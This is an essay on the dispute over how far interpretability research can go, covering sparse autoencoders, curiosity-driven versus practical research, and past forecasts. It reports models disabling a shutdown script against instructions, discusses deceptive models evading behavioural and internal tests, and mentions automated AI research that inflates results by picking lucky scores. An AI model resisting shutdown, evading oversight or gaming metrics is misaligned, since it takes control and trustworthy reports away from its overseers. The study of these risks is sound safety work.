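Neel Nanda once hoped to understand models almost completely, but he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this most ambitious vision was probably dead. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* names several obstacles. Causal experiments give unclear results because models compensate for damage, and models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use. Modern models also reason at length, use tools and choose words partly at random, so explaining how a model picks one word covers only a small part of what it does.

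Another obstacle is the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error includes things the model represents, not just interference between known features.

Nanda's team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept nearly all of this, but they think an explanation that omits the unusual cases is of little use for safety. Nanda's team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to put a limit on how much damage it could do.

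The right conclusion may depend on the kind of danger. To pursue a secret plan over many steps, a model would probably need some organised way to represent the plan, and researchers might find that representation in the part of the model they can interpret. But a model wouldn't need one to react disastrously to a single odd input.

The team's study of shutdown resistance illustrates its approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, and was told it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when directly asked to allow the shutdown. Without needing to look inside the model, the researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept being shut down. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always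 complied.

But Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The simple explanation seems to have been right for Gemini, but it didn't account for every model's behavior. Nanda's team could only guess why the Codex models resisted, since it had no access to their weights.

The team recommends that the next person to enter the field or change projects choose something more practical, because it suspects that too many researchers already do basic science out of curiosity. It doesn't say that ambitious research should stop, and it admits that it's hard to tell how many researchers are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A survey could settle that, and the recommendation would be much weaker if the number were small.

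In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson still call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and present a new version. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) attributes much of the conflict over them to the difference between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. Nanda's team agrees, so its remaining disagreement with Anthropic is more about how much effort autoencoders deserve than about what they can do.

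### Understanding and future models

Gao thinks that partial methods will fail when models change. He compares them to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears, with no idea when it will come back. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and look at its state. Without one, programmers print a few values and piece together a picture that may be misleading. When they use a debugger, they often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong.

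His argument works best for knowledge of why a method succeeds. Knowledge of particular circuits may not outlast the models that contain them. A circuit that closes strings in one small transformer may not exist in the next one, and researchers still can't predict which mechanisms different models will share. A recipe such as subtracting one average activation from another depends on much less, since it only requires the new model to represent the concept as a direction. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes the more general claim that studying today's networks helps to predict future ones.

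A commenter who supports Gao gives another reason to want deeper understanding. Practical methods usually find a warning signal inside a model, then use that signal to train the model or choose between versions of it. This favours models that no longer show the signal, whether or not they have stopped misbehaving. Researchers who understood the cause of the misbehaviour could correct it directly, and might be harder to fool. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a detailed explanation is harder for a model to evade than a simple probe. Researchers could test this by training some models against explanations and others against probes, then comparing how soon each method stops working.

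### Curiosity and near-term impact

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to how Nanda's team chooses its projects. In a comment on the announcement, he argued that people who ask which work will have the most impact within ten years are less likely to make important discoveries, because such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before working out the theory. Ngo regards interpretability and the theoretical study of agents as almost the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good, so he thinks much could be lost if interpretability becomes more like the rest.

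Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, engineering-like steps, including much of what people normally call science. He expects such steps to reduce the risk from AI substantially, even if none of them solves the whole problem. Ngo answered that this would require luck, and that engineering work can also do harm. They disagree mainly about whether many small improvements can make AI safe, and they can't settle that from interpretability's past results.

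Curiosity sometimes leads to great discoveries, as it did for Newton, but people remember him because he succeeded. Judging curiosity as a strategy would also require counting the researchers who followed theirs and found nothing. Another participant in the thread pointed out that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo thinks that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field pursued measurable scores instead. He acknowledged that such an account is easy to construct after the fact.

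Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce rarer but larger successes, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. As a compromise, its researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task on which the new insight helps. If they find none, they may extend the time once. This limit would have ruled out the thousands of hours Cammarata spent with InceptionV1, but he spent most of those hours without noticing the V shape in the neuron for cats and cars.

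Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, trying many tools on a puzzling behaviour until it finds an explanation. The team uses objective tasks to check the final explanation, but finds them little help in getting there. Nanda's team considers this group unusually successful and doubts that most researchers could work the same way. Still, Lindsey's researchers followed their curiosity and produced results that helped to test a commercial model, which suggests that Ngo and Nanda's team disagree more in principle than in practice.

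### Partial evidence about deception

Some critics think that partial progress is worthless for the field's main safety goal, because an investigator either knows whether a model is scheming or doesn't. Nanda disagrees in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), because he values interpretability as a second source of evidence whose mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. But he no longer believes that it is a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. He used to think it was, and that it was perhaps the only way, because a deceptive AI can control what it says more easily than what it thinks. He now calls that reasoning an "isolated demand for rigor", because people rightly distrust behavioural tests but forget that interpretability has serious problems of its own, such as the errors in its best tools.

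Testing a model's internals adds to a behavioural test when it catches deceptive models that the behavioural test missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and the behavioural test catches half of these without flagging any honest models. Of the 950 models that pass, 50 are deceptive, or 5.3%. If the internal test catches half of those 50, then 25 of the remaining 925 are deceptive, or 2.7%. If it catches only models that the behavioural test already caught, the figure stays at 5.3%.

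So partial evidence can be valuable, and the critics' argument fails. But the evidence has to come from a test that makes different mistakes. If a model recognises both tests and suspends its plan during both, the internal test adds little. Even if the tests were independent, high reliability would require many of them. Nanda suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If each independent test caught half of the deceptive models that reached it, catching 99.9% of them would take ten tests.

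Weak evidence can also do harm if people mistake it for strong evidence. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper raised this concern about Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. He suspected that the company's interpretability research might be better explained as "safety washing" (using research to look responsible) than as practical safety work. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had told the British Parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding AI models, and Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to such beliefs. Commenters replied that Chris Olah had publicly said how much remained to be done, and that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its own false claim. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought researchers should write in ways that are harder to misuse.

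### Forecasts and their outcomes

Forecasts are a check on these arguments, because people who understand where a field is going should be able to predict some of its results. In May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, later let people bet on whether researchers would achieve eight of the ten within a year. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei announced a goal for 2027 and separately bet on a later date.

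| Forecast or question | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next autoencoder paper will probably do three listed things and probably not do seven others (Casper) | May 2024 | Right on all ten, by his own scoring |
| Will researchers achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet? (Manifold) | 2024 | No |
| The market's 63% is too low for the chance that autoencoders will beat other methods at a practical task within a year (Casper) | October 2024 | Most published comparisons over the next year went against autoencoders |
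| "Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (Amodei, as Anthropic's goal) | April 2025 | Not reached |
| An "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years (Amodei, as a strong bet) | April 2025 | Due between 2030 and 2035 |

Casper gave probabilities of 80–99% to three things he expected Anthropic's paper to do: check that features look sensible to people, demonstrate steering with hand-picked features, and give a hand-picked example of a useful kind of task. He gave 5–25% to each of seven others, including finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could, and using an autoencoder to detect unusual inputs. The paper did only the first three.

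He nevertheless concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was his probability:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

The paper did 3 of the ten things, and his probabilities sum to 3.74, so the score is −0.74. If the ten outcomes were independent and his probabilities correct, the count would typically vary by about 1 in either direction, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary and doesn't show that the paper was disappointing. His complaint that it lacked comparisons with other methods is much better supported, because the paper's contents show it directly.

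The Manifold question is less informative than it looks. The first three things had already happened, so "yes" required five of the other seven, and Casper thought several of those were unlikely to work. Researchers could have achieved four of the seven and the answer would still have been "no". The question's creator assumed the answer was no, allowed a few days for objections, and closed it in June 2025.

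By October 2024 Casper had become more hopeful. He made eight new predictions about the next autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave a 60% chance that it would fix a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could. These predictions are hard to score. A member of DeepMind's team pointed out that a company might spread its results over several papers or publish a negative one, and advised him to set dates instead. DeepMind's report of March 2025 could count as the next paper, and the results of its main experiment were unfavourable to autoencoders.

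Amodei's statement about 2027 was a goal, not a prediction, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. If it means the start, Anthropic has almost certainly missed the goal, given how little tools that use a model's internals helped in *AuditBench*; otherwise it has another year. Success will be hard to judge, though, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to show how many would count as "most".

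The longer-term bet is also vague about method. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active during a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Companies could therefore build something that deserves the name "MRI for AI" without reverse-engineering anything, and both Amodei and his critics could then claim to have been right.

Most of the errors in these forecasts come from expecting too much of autoencoders. Like Casper in October 2024, Nanda's team and Kantamneni and colleagues expected more from them than their own experiments later showed. Nanda's team says it would also have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from recognising tests. None of the dated forecasts mentions natural-language autoencoders or a return to studying neurons, which produced many of the main results of 2026. These few forecasts by prominent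 people weren't collected systematically, so they don't show what most practitioners expected.

### The assumptions that divide them

Experts disagree partly because they allow the research different amounts of time. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will arrive in two to five. But a belief that time is short doesn't by itself favour practical research. Amodei thought in April 2025 that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and concluded that the world should invest more in ambitious research because he believed a breakthrough was near. A commenter who supports Gao would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort with a lot of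 help from AI. By that standard, slow progress up to 2026 is only mildly discouraging.

**Need for completeness.** A mathematician asked Gao whether researchers might explain a model's behaviour on one kind of input after another but never be able to combine the explanations into a single account. This would be a success for Nanda's purposes, because each explanation could improve monitoring on the inputs it covers. It wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a guarantee, because a dangerous input might belong to a kind nobody had studied.

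**How much future systems will resemble today's.** Gao expects the most powerful systems to look very different from today's models, while Nanda's team thinks the first truly dangerous ones will probably be fairly similar. If Gao is right, his own circuits may not carry over either, since he found them in transformers. Nanda's team suggests that people who expect a big change should study topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different designs. One of its examples is superposition, but Cammarata has since called that idea mistaken about the networks that inspired it.

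**Help from AI systems.** Nanda says he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems worked on interpretability. They might make breakthroughs, or do things that are impractical for people, such as inspecting every feature in a dictionary. There are early signs that AI labour changes what is feasible. For example, AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. But AI labour could also produce many false improvements. In the discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, one commenter suspected that many such gains are noise, because an AI can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever happens to score best. The commenter cited a different automated project, whose last recorded improvement came from changing the random seed.
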